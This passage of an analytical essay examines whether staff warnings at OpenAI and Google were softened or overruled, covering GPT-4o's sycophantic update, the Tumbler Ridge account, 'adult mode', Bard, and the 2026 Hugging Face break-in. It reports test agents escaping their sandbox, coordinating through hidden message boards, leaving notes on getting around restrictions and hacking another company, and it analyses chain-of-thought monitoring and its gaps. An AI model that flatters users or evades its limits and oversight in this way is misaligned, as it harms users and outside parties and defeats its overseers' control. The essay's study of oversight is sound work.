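Leike's posts describe a long argument about resources and priorities, which leaders heard and he lost. Despite their timing, the posts don't mention the week of tests on GPT-4o. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned that February, before the GPT-4o tests, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. So safety work had probably been rushed before May, and David Robinson's essay of October 2026 suggests it was rushed again afterward.

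### "Slightly off"

The framework's tests looked for catastrophic risks such as help with building biological weapons. A year later GPT-4o caused a problem those tests did not cover. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

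OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this probably happened. OpenAI trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model towards answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

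Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour, and safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the update with everyone else's. Experienced staff talked to the model too, which the company calls a "vibe check". None of the formal tests measured sycophancy. The automated results looked good and the users in the trial liked the update, but some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

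OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched the update and says it did so because trial users reacted positively. The post-mortem uses "we" throughout, so readers can't tell who made the decision, and it doesn't record any tester asking for a delay.

Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours. It called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers' assessments had been "hinting at something important".

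The testers only hinted at a problem, which is the gentlest of Fischer and Orasanu's six ways to word a warning, and they may have known more than they said. According to the post-mortem, they were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a fuller account. The vibe check was the job of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member said the team had found that the update felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

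If that is right, the people who examined the model had identified the fault as sycophancy, but those deciding on the launch had only a vague impression to consider. The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, because the team could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without writing it in the test results. The testers may also have spoken plainly, and somebody may have condensed their words later. The post-mortem puts only "felt" in quotation marks, so "slightly" may be OpenAI's word rather than the testers'.

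A full warning might have looked like this, with invented numbers:

> In 40 conversations where the user was plainly wrong, the update agreed with the user 31 times and the current version 12 times. I expect the update to do the same with most people who ask for personal advice, and some of them will act on its answers. We should hold the update for three days and run 500 more of these conversations on both versions. If the update is no worse than the current version, I will withdraw this warning.

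That would have given the leaders a count to weigh against the figures from the trial. It wouldn't have required new science, because Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own.

The leaders could also have noticed that the trial was bad evidence on this particular point. How far a good trial result should reassure them depends on the ratio

P(users like the update, if it flatters them) ÷ P(users like the update, if it doesn't)

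If the model was equally likely to get a good result whether or not it flattered users, the result was not evidence either way about flattery. People enjoy flattery, so a flattering model was probably more likely to do well, and the good result should have made the leaders slightly more worried. Instead they treated it as a reason to discount the testers. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the tests and trials overrule the testers' vibe checks.

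OpenAI announced several changes to its process. The most important was a commitment to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the measured results look good. It also said that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy before release,
- give the hands-on testers' findings more weight,
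- sometimes let volunteers try an update early, and
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

Under the first commitment, a tester whose only objection is that a model feels wrong can in principle stop its release. But someone else has to agree, and the post-mortem does not specify who.

The withdrawal didn't end the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman said had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They don't tie those cases to the April update, which was in use for only a few days.

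Their investigation also describes a quieter suggestion that may be a better example of softening. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Safety researchers at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to suggest a break to people in very long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they "weren't sure how hard to push" the product team for it. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous. The idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. ChatGPT now suggests breaks.

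The researchers may have held back to avoid annoying the product team, which would count as softening their objections. Or they may have doubted what the study proved, since lonely people might use a chatbot more even if it hadn't made them lonely.

### The account that OpenAI did not report

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were children, five of them students at the local secondary school. Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's staff had debated whether to tell the police about the account.

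Summaries of the *Journal*'s report differ on who decided not to alert the Canadian police. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed doing so, and management decided against it. According to Fortune (2026), the dozen employees debated the question and decided against it themselves, in which case colleagues, rather than management, overruled those who wanted to alert the police.

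OpenAI referred users to the police only if it saw a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and a spokesperson said this account did not meet that threshold. The company closed the account instead.

The word "imminent" mattered a great deal because the shooting came eight months after the flag. A reviewer could have judged correctly that this user might attack people one day and still have found no grounds for a referral. A strict rule is defensible because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and many people write about violence they will never commit. If one flagged account in 1,000 belonged to a future attacker, reporting every flagged account would send the police to 999 other people for each attacker. But requiring signs of an attack soon would also exclude many people the police would have had time to help.

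Families and survivors have since sued, and their complaints give a more damaging account of the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed on 2 September. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators concluded the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, then allegedly overruled them. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision, which means the plaintiffs believe this but do not know it at first hand.

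Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision. He said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that political and public-relations factors played no part. In his statement, Kwon didn't say whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

British Columbia's lawsuit, filed on 21 September, alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province relies on the whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*, so the lawsuit is not independent support. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the complaint also alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and that the leaders replied that the case fell short of a "higher threshold".

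If the lawsuits describe the recommendation accurately, the investigators called the threat credible and asked for a specific action, without softening the warning. The disagreement would then have been mostly about whether the threat was "imminent", and the leaders could have correctly followed a company rule that was itself wrong.

OpenAI has more or less conceded that the rule was wrong. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February that it had loosened its criteria several months earlier with the help of mental health, behavioural and police experts. The new criteria allow that someone may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. She wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would report it under these criteria.

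She also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name. The Logic reported that Solomon then asked the company to look again at other cases it had flagged in the past year, and that Altman told him it was already doing so. In April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

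CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a US judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with only narrow redactions. The conversations should help outsiders judge how alarming the account looked in June 2025, if they can set aside what happened later. They won't show what the reviewers told their leaders. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its policies and its dealings with the shooter, but the company is contesting that order in court.

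### The "adult mode"

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI had barred developers from using its models for adult content since 2021, after an internal argument about Replika, an app whose users were falling in love with its chatbots. Altman defended the new feature as a way of treating adult users like adults.

Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president in charge of product policy, opposed "Adult Mode". She was concerned about users' well-being and children's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed 'Adult Mode' for alleged discrimination* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources said she told colleagues she opposed it, but nobody has published a memo or email in which she raised her objections with Altman.

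OpenAI fired her in early January 2026. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reports that the stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she calls "absolutely false". The company says it did not dismiss her over any issue she had raised, according to TechSpot.

Outsiders can't tell which side is right because they haven't seen the evidence behind the complaint. The timing is consistent with a company looking for a pretext to remove a critic, but an executive who opposes a product can also be the subject of a genuine complaint.

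Beiermeister was far from the only opponent of the feature. PoweredByAI's *OpenAI abandons yet another side quest* (2026) describes a heated meeting in January between executives and the company's outside advisers on well-being. The advisers opposed the plan unanimously, and one warned that OpenAI might be building a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The age-checking system also mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had around 100 million under-age users a week, so at that rate the system would have let in about 12 million of them.

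OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic chat feature twice, then put it on hold indefinitely in late March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from all three groups. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, the same week, so it may also have been cutting side projects. According to Android Authority, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

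Beiermeister lost her job, and OpenAI has so far not released the product she opposed. The failure of the age checks supports her concern about children. It is unknown whether her objection helped stop the feature, since investors' doubts and a 12% error rate might have been enough on their own.

### Softened, overruled or undetermined

| Case | Did staff soften the warning? | Did leaders overrule it? |
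|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Undetermined | Probably, on the schedule |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Probably | Yes |
| Tumbler Ridge account, 2025 | Probably not | Probably |
| Adult mode, 2025–26 | Undetermined | Undetermined |

The only unqualified "yes" is based on OpenAI's own admission that it weighed the testers' doubts and launched anyway. The other entries depend on anonymous interviews, claims in lawsuits and company statements, not on dated messages like those that staff sent before the Hugging Face break-in. In the GPT-4o tests, leaders kept the launch date but agreed to a fallback, so they made a partial concession. The adult mode entry is undetermined because OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister before making a final decision about the feature.

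"Probably" in the row for the 2025 update is based largely on three employees' recollection of a Slack channel. If the channel's messages showed that the team had been as unsure as "slightly off" suggests, the testers told the leaders what they believed, and the leaders overruled them.

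## Who warned OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and what were they told?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives in writing that OpenAI wasn't watching such tests closely enough. No similar exchange has emerged about GPT-4o or the adult mode.

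### The emails

The *New York Times* reported the exchange on 29 September 2026, after reviewing the emails. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü summarized the story in *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*. The two employees told senior executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of their abilities and safety. The executives told them to finish the tests as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no additional security protocols followed.

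In this account, the executives didn't dispute that the monitoring was inadequate, and said they were continuing because of the release schedule. But a short paraphrase like this one could easily leave out a line such as "we're working on it".

Reporting by Reuters also supports what the employees said about monitoring. In July, four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. They said OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. A spokesperson said the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples when asked.

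OpenAI has since conceded the point about monitoring. Its first statement on the break-in, which KQED quotes, listed "monitoring during internal testing" among the things it needed to strengthen. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described monitors that look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The monitors covered many of the company's largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in.

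So the employees were right that there was a gap, but they may not have foreseen a break-in at another company. They could have objected to unwatched tests for a more ordinary reason, such as the risk that models would cheat and make the scores worthless.

### Signs in the test systems

Signs of trouble had also been building in OpenAI's computer systems since the spring, according to the company's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August.

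On 12 May, agents that should have been working alone began leaving messages for one another on a service they all used to fetch software. In the first message, an agent asked for a file it needed for its task and couldn't get. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom the team told, if anyone.

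A month later, on 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test and found that they were using a message board to help them move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. That may have seemed reasonable, since a hacking test could be expected to set off such alerts.

The agents' activity then grew so heavy that it knocked the shared service offline late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had found and rebuilt the service. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

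The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and shut it down without help from OpenAI, then announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It realized its agents were responsible on 20 July, after an alert about different activity inside its own systems. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, that alert would not have gone off, and Hugging Face might have worked out who was responsible first, because its investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server.

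| Date in 2026 | Sign, warning or reply | Who knew, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the break-in | Two employees warn by email that tests lack proper monitoring | Senior executives tell them to keep the tests moving fast |
| 20 April | An agent leaves the first known file on the shared service | OpenAI has not reported anyone noticing |
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message to other agents | OpenAI has not reported anyone noticing |
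| About 26 May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet | An internal team sees both; its response is unknown |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents control the shared service | They rebuild it, and tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | OpenAI has not reported anyone noticing |
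| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face stops the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI stops the tests and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public learns who was responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings | The public learns of the earlier signs |
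| 29 September | The *New York Times* reports the emails | The public learns of the employees' warning |

The apparent start of the trouble has moved back with each new account. The timeline Reuters compiled in July began with escape attempts on 9 July. In early August, two OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference that the origins went back to 7 May (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*). By the end of August, OpenAI's earliest entry was 20 April. The dates differ partly because the accounts count different kinds of events as the start, such as a stray file rather than an escape attempt.

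But some staff had been describing earlier trouble all along. An anonymous employee told *Time* in July that "models have broken out of sandboxes before", meaning the sealed-off environments in which they run. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had found notes an agent had written, apparently for later versions of itself, explaining how to get around internal restrictions.

### Who knew what

By 5 July, senior executives at OpenAI knew that employees thought the tests were poorly monitored. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet, and the on-call responders of 27 June had also seen the message board. But the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know the board existed or understand why communication between the agents mattered.

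Because the problem looked like a security fault, they closed the hole and restarted the tests. If they had known that agents had been sharing discoveries for weeks, they would have had reason to expect the agents to look for another hole. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, which was the most visible sign of the deeper problem.

OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its categories for safety and security incidents. A security engineer might see a weakness to repair, while a researcher who studies misbehaving models might see agents that had learned to ignore their limits. Both would be partly right. Stasser and Titus's students had the advantage of sitting in the same room, but they had a similar problem because each knew something the rest of the group didn't.

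None of this shows that anyone withheld an objection. The internal team may have reported what it saw in May to a manager who toned it down, may have told nobody who could act, or may not have been worried. The decision on 27 June was probably a misjudgement by the on-call staff. OpenAI hasn't described anyone asking them to stop the test, so there is no evidence that they overruled a colleague.

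On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its shorter account for the public it wrote that they "should have". Only the second wording admits a mistake. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, quoted the "could have" wording but wrote more bluntly that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

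An outside review does not settle how OpenAI handled the warnings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did, based on six days that three researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent at OpenAI. The review's scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. Nearly all the records the researchers examined dated from 7 July or later, after the people involved had missed the main signs.

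### Would better monitoring have caught it sooner?

OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitors it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents often wrote frankly about what they were doing, so a monitor would have had plenty of evidence to detect. One that declined to join in described the activity as "clearly infrastructure hacking". Another wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and added in the same passage that it still had a goal to reach.

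The company already had monitors running elsewhere, so it wouldn't have had to invent a new method for the tests. It is less clear whether monitors from earlier in the year would have done as well as the August version. When OpenAI reviewed the incident, it used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the August system included those improvements, its success on the July records is weaker evidence that earlier monitors would have caught the behaviour.

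It is also unclear what the employees wanted. They might have meant monitors that read every agent's reasoning, or more people checking the tests. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, an average of about nine a minute, which is more than one person could have read.

OpenAI could have spot-checked its agents' transcripts, but the checks might have come too late to prevent the break-in. A few hours after the first post on the main message board, just over 50 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents had found it. If there were 30,000 agents in total, someone who read 50 randomly chosen transcripts that evening would have had about an 8% chance of picking one from an agent that had found the board. By the afternoon of 11 July, the break-in had begun and about 700 agents were taking part in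 the attack. The same check would then have had a 69% chance of finding one of them, which could have limited the damage.

An automated monitor that read everything could have done better. Even then, somebody had to act on the alert:

P(tests stop in time) = P(an alert comes in time) × P(staff stop the tests, given the alert)

On 27 June a tool raised the alarm and responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing, but the test went on. In early July, staff interrupted the tests for about two days and then restarted them. It therefore isn't safe to assume that staff will almost always stop a test after an alarm. To use invented figures, if a monitor had a 95% chance of raising the alarm in time and staff had a 50% chance of then stopping the tests, the overall chance of stopping them in time would be about 48%.

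The monitoring would very probably have revealed the agents' behaviour sooner, but it might not have prevented the break-in. The instruction to work fast could have both left the tests unmonitored and made staff reluctant to interrupt them. No public evidence connects that instruction to the decision on 27 June, and the on-call staff may never have heard of it.

Stopping the tests earlier would probably have caused little delay. The interruption in July set work back about two days, whereas OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The on-call staff couldn't have known that in June, but they did know the agents were using an unapproved channel to move around the network.

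### Overruled, but was it softened?

The objection reached executives who had the power to change the tests. They answered it, but the employees say nothing changed as a result. On that evidence, the executives overruled them, more clearly than in any OpenAI case from 2024 and 2025 except the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

The claim that no new protocols followed is the weakest part of the evidence, because it comes from the two employees. The monitors were still not running on these tests in July, though OpenAI might already have been extending its monitoring too slowly for the employees to notice.

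Whether the employees softened their warning is much harder to tell. Sözcü describes them as expressing concern in one sentence and as warning executives in the next. A reporter could fairly summarise either of these invented emails in the same way:

> It would be good to have more monitoring on the new models during tests.

> Nobody is watching these models while they practise hacking. We should stop the tests until somebody is.

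The first is close to a hint, while the second is a blunt request to stop. Politeness theory predicts something closer to the first, since the employees were asking powerful people to accept a delay. But the theory describes a tendency, and these two employees may have been exceptions. Even the full text wouldn't settle the question without evidence of what they privately believed.

The accounts of the emails cover two of the five parts of a full warning: what the employees had seen and, roughly, what they wanted done. They don't mention how likely the employees thought an accident was, how bad it might be, or what would have reassured them. If the emails also left these out, the executives had to weigh a definite delay to the release against a danger whose likelihood and severity the employees hadn't stated.

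They could have asked, though, or looked at the evidence outside the company. The research organisation Epoch AI concluded after the break-in that independent tests had already shown that, with their safeguards off, leading models could find weaknesses in real software and write working attacks. But Epoch thought the details would have been hard to predict.

More documents may come out. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the break-in, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Sabin.

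The two employees weren't the first to complain about security. In November, Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) described warnings dating back to before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came to think management cared more about keeping up with competitors. These warnings were mostly about outsiders, including foreign governments, getting hold of OpenAI's secrets, so they don't show that anyone else had objected to the unmonitored tests.

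The employees' complaints make it harder to treat the executives' answer to the emails as a single bad decision on a busy day. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Asked about the complaints, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job".

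### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible for the break-in and restricted access to its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while many of its employees were calling for a wider slowdown. During the pause, it moved staff to security and safety work and cut its research systems' access to the internet. One Reuters source said a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers moved to security in August.

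OpenAI's new monitoring rule is the change closest to what the two employees seem to have wanted. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. For models in the more powerful Astra class, the rule also covers all other tool use.

OpenAI also now sends serious alerts to staff at any hour, and they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the responders needed a reason to stop the test. Under the new rule, "we know what the agents are doing" would not be enough to let it continue, because the alarm was real. NASA made the opposite change on the night before the Challenger launch, when it put the burden of proof on those who wanted to delay. However, the 30-minute rule might not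 have covered the June alert, because OpenAI wrote it for its new monitors and that alert came from an ordinary security tool.

The company was also working on ways to stop tests automatically if nobody responded. This matters because the monitoring system can fail to shut a model down, as it did in the later incident that Robinson cites.

For warnings that come from people, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. According to the technical report, these rules would cover misbehaviour that employees notice. If they had existed in May, the team that saw the message board would have known whom to tell, and leaders might have known about it by July.

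On 3 November OpenAI announced that an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, would help test its defences. That autumn it also raised its rewards for reporting security flaws, to as much as $172,000 for exceptional findings, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

The escalation rules would be less helpful to the two employees who wrote the emails. OpenAI described a system that ranks incidents by severity after a model has done something. The employees objected to a missing safeguard before they could point to any harm, and OpenAI's description doesn't specify who must answer that kind of warning or how soon.

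## What became of objections at Google?

Google's best-known dispute over a launch came in early 2023, a year before OpenAI cut its tests of GPT-4o to a week. Google was rushing to release Bard, a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, and asked employees to try it first. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, quotes some of their responses. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another that its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

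In February an employee had written in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that the chatbot's answers were unreliable. The employee didn't soften the objection, but posting it to a large group meant that no particular person had to answer it. Bloomberg's account doesn't include a reply from any leader.

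### The Bard risk evaluation

Two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI principles, objected more formally. In March they submitted a risk evaluation of Bard and recommended blocking its release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report. They believed the chatbot was not ready, despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the *Times* that the group's director, Jen Gennai, took out the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

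Gennai disputes this. She told the *Times* that Bard was only an experiment, so her reviewers were not meant to comment on the decision to launch. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" in the document and added more risks and harms to it. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, because she had sent the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

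The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In her published replies, Gennai doesn't deny removing the recommendation to stop, and she explains why she thinks the reviewers shouldn't have made one. She may also have added risks to the list while describing each as less severe. In that case, the senior leaders would have received a longer list than the reviewers wrote, in milder terms and without the recommendation. Anyone who judged the document by the number of risks would have thought it more cautious than the original.

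If the anonymous sources are right, the reviewers made their objection without softening it, and Gennai then overruled them and weakened it before passing it on, so the senior leaders never had to reject a recommendation to block the launch. By Gennai's account, she kept the reviewers within their role and gave the leaders more to consider. Comparing the two versions of the document would settle most of this, but nobody has published them. The leaders may also have heard from elsewhere that staff wanted to stop Bard, because many people had read the February note.

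Gennai's superiors wanted a launch. After ChatGPT appeared, Kent Walker, then Google's top lawyer, told the executives on a review council that releasing AI products was the company's priority. In a recording that the *Times* reviewed, Gennai summed up his message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." In December she had told her group that a score of "80, 85 percent" on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch, though child safety still required 100%. The two reviewers therefore had reason to expect that Gennai would not welcome their recommendation to block Bard three months later.

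Employees told Bloomberg that leaders thought the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if Google called it an "experiment". According to Gennai, the label also took the launch decision away from reviewers. That gives a company a reason to use the label for its least finished products, which need the most review. Releasing a product as an experiment has some merit, since a limited release exposes fewer people to bad advice. A Google representative told Business Insider that many people recognised that the company had released Bard conservatively (*Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard*, 2023).

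An anonymous former employee later repeated the claim about the edited review in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. Google replied that the claims were old, reflected one former employee's view and misrepresented how it launches products. The former employee may have been one of the two people the *Times* had cited, in which case the Fox report doesn't add an independent witness.

### An email to three chief executives

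Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, has published a much fuller record of an objection. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) reproduces several of his messages and describes the responses he received.

Turner's campaign began with immigration, not the Pentagon. In January 2026, officers of the US Department of Homeland Security shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner found that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department and asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, how he could help end those sales. Dean suggested emailing Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive; Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind; and Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud. Turner emailed them in February, but none of them replied.

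In his email, Turner urged Google to "immediately stop working with ICE", the immigration enforcement agency, and with the rest of the Department of Homeland Security, including through intermediaries. He cited reports of abuses in detention centres and a government inventory that listed Google among the department's AI suppliers.

The rest of the email is gentler. Turner first assures the executives that his concern isn't political. He calls the agency's operations "troubling from a human rights perspective" and warns of "reputational risk". Near the end, he writes that he loves working at Google. He doesn't mention the killings, although he writes in the essay that anger over Pretti's death drove him to act. That suggests he softened the objection, but the evidence of his anger comes from that essay, which he published months later. He may also have thought that executives would take a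 commercial risk more seriously than an employee's anger.

A busy reader could easily set the email aside. It contains no question, deadline for a reply or request for a meeting. Turner doesn't mention anything he would do if the recipients ignored him. Each of the three could also assume that another would reply.

Turner had already concluded that a speech about ethics wouldn't move Pichai, and that Google wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit. He thought only the threat of losing a few hard-to-replace people would matter. The email to Pichai made no such threat, and Turner was in no position to make one on his own.

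The silence that followed wasn't a response to his objection to the military contract, because the email didn't mention one.

### Hearts and signatures

That objection began in late February, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its contract's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The press reported that Google was close to letting the military use its Gemini models for all lawful purposes in classified work. On 26 February Turner wrote in a DeepMind discussion channel that "we should stand strong with Anthropic", and asked colleagues how to make Google's AI principles hold under pressure. The post received more than 125 heart reactions.

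In Fischer and Orasanu's terms, he combined a statement of shared obligation with a query, and addressed both to his colleagues. But he also meant some of his posts in the channel for senior people. He thought it would be presumptuous for a research scientist to tell them directly what to consider, so he posted his arguments where he knew some of them would be reading. Politeness theory describes almost this exact tactic. A leader who reads a remark addressed to someone else can act on it or ignore it without having to refuse anything. Turner adds that the channel later let colleagues hint, deniably, that they would leave over a deal.

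Turner noted who had reacted with a heart and invited them privately to sign a petition to Dean. About 250 people signed in a day or two. They asked Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed two red lines, on surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons without human oversight.

According to a footnote that the *New York Times* quoted from the petition, many signatories opposed "warrantless surveillance of any citizens of the world" but had left this out "to increase the probability of achieving our request". The petition contains both what people wanted and the smaller thing they asked for, so it is unusually good evidence of a softened objection. Dean could see the stronger view by reading the footnote, though anyone who summarised the petition for Pichai would probably have dropped it. Turner now regrets the omission, since the signatories gave up part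 of what they wanted before anyone had refused it.

Dean had no known formal power over the contract, but he was among the most admired people at the company and could press Pichai. In March he was one of 18 people from Google DeepMind who signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner had recruited eight of the 18. The *Times* later reported that the Google signatures had added to some officials' worry that the company might back out of a military deal, as it had in 2018. So the brief put some pressure on the negotiations, but it contained no request that Google turn down a contract.

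### Lunch with Jeff Dean

Meanwhile, senior managers kept telling Turner that leadership cared about the same issues and would not sign a deal. He wrote a memo on why he thought it would, citing Google's many government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases, and shared it widely. As far as he could tell, he convinced none of the managers. A manager who sincerely expects no deal has little reason to pass a warning about one to Pichai, so the managers' confidence could have kept Turner's objection from reaching him as effectively as a refusal to pass it on.

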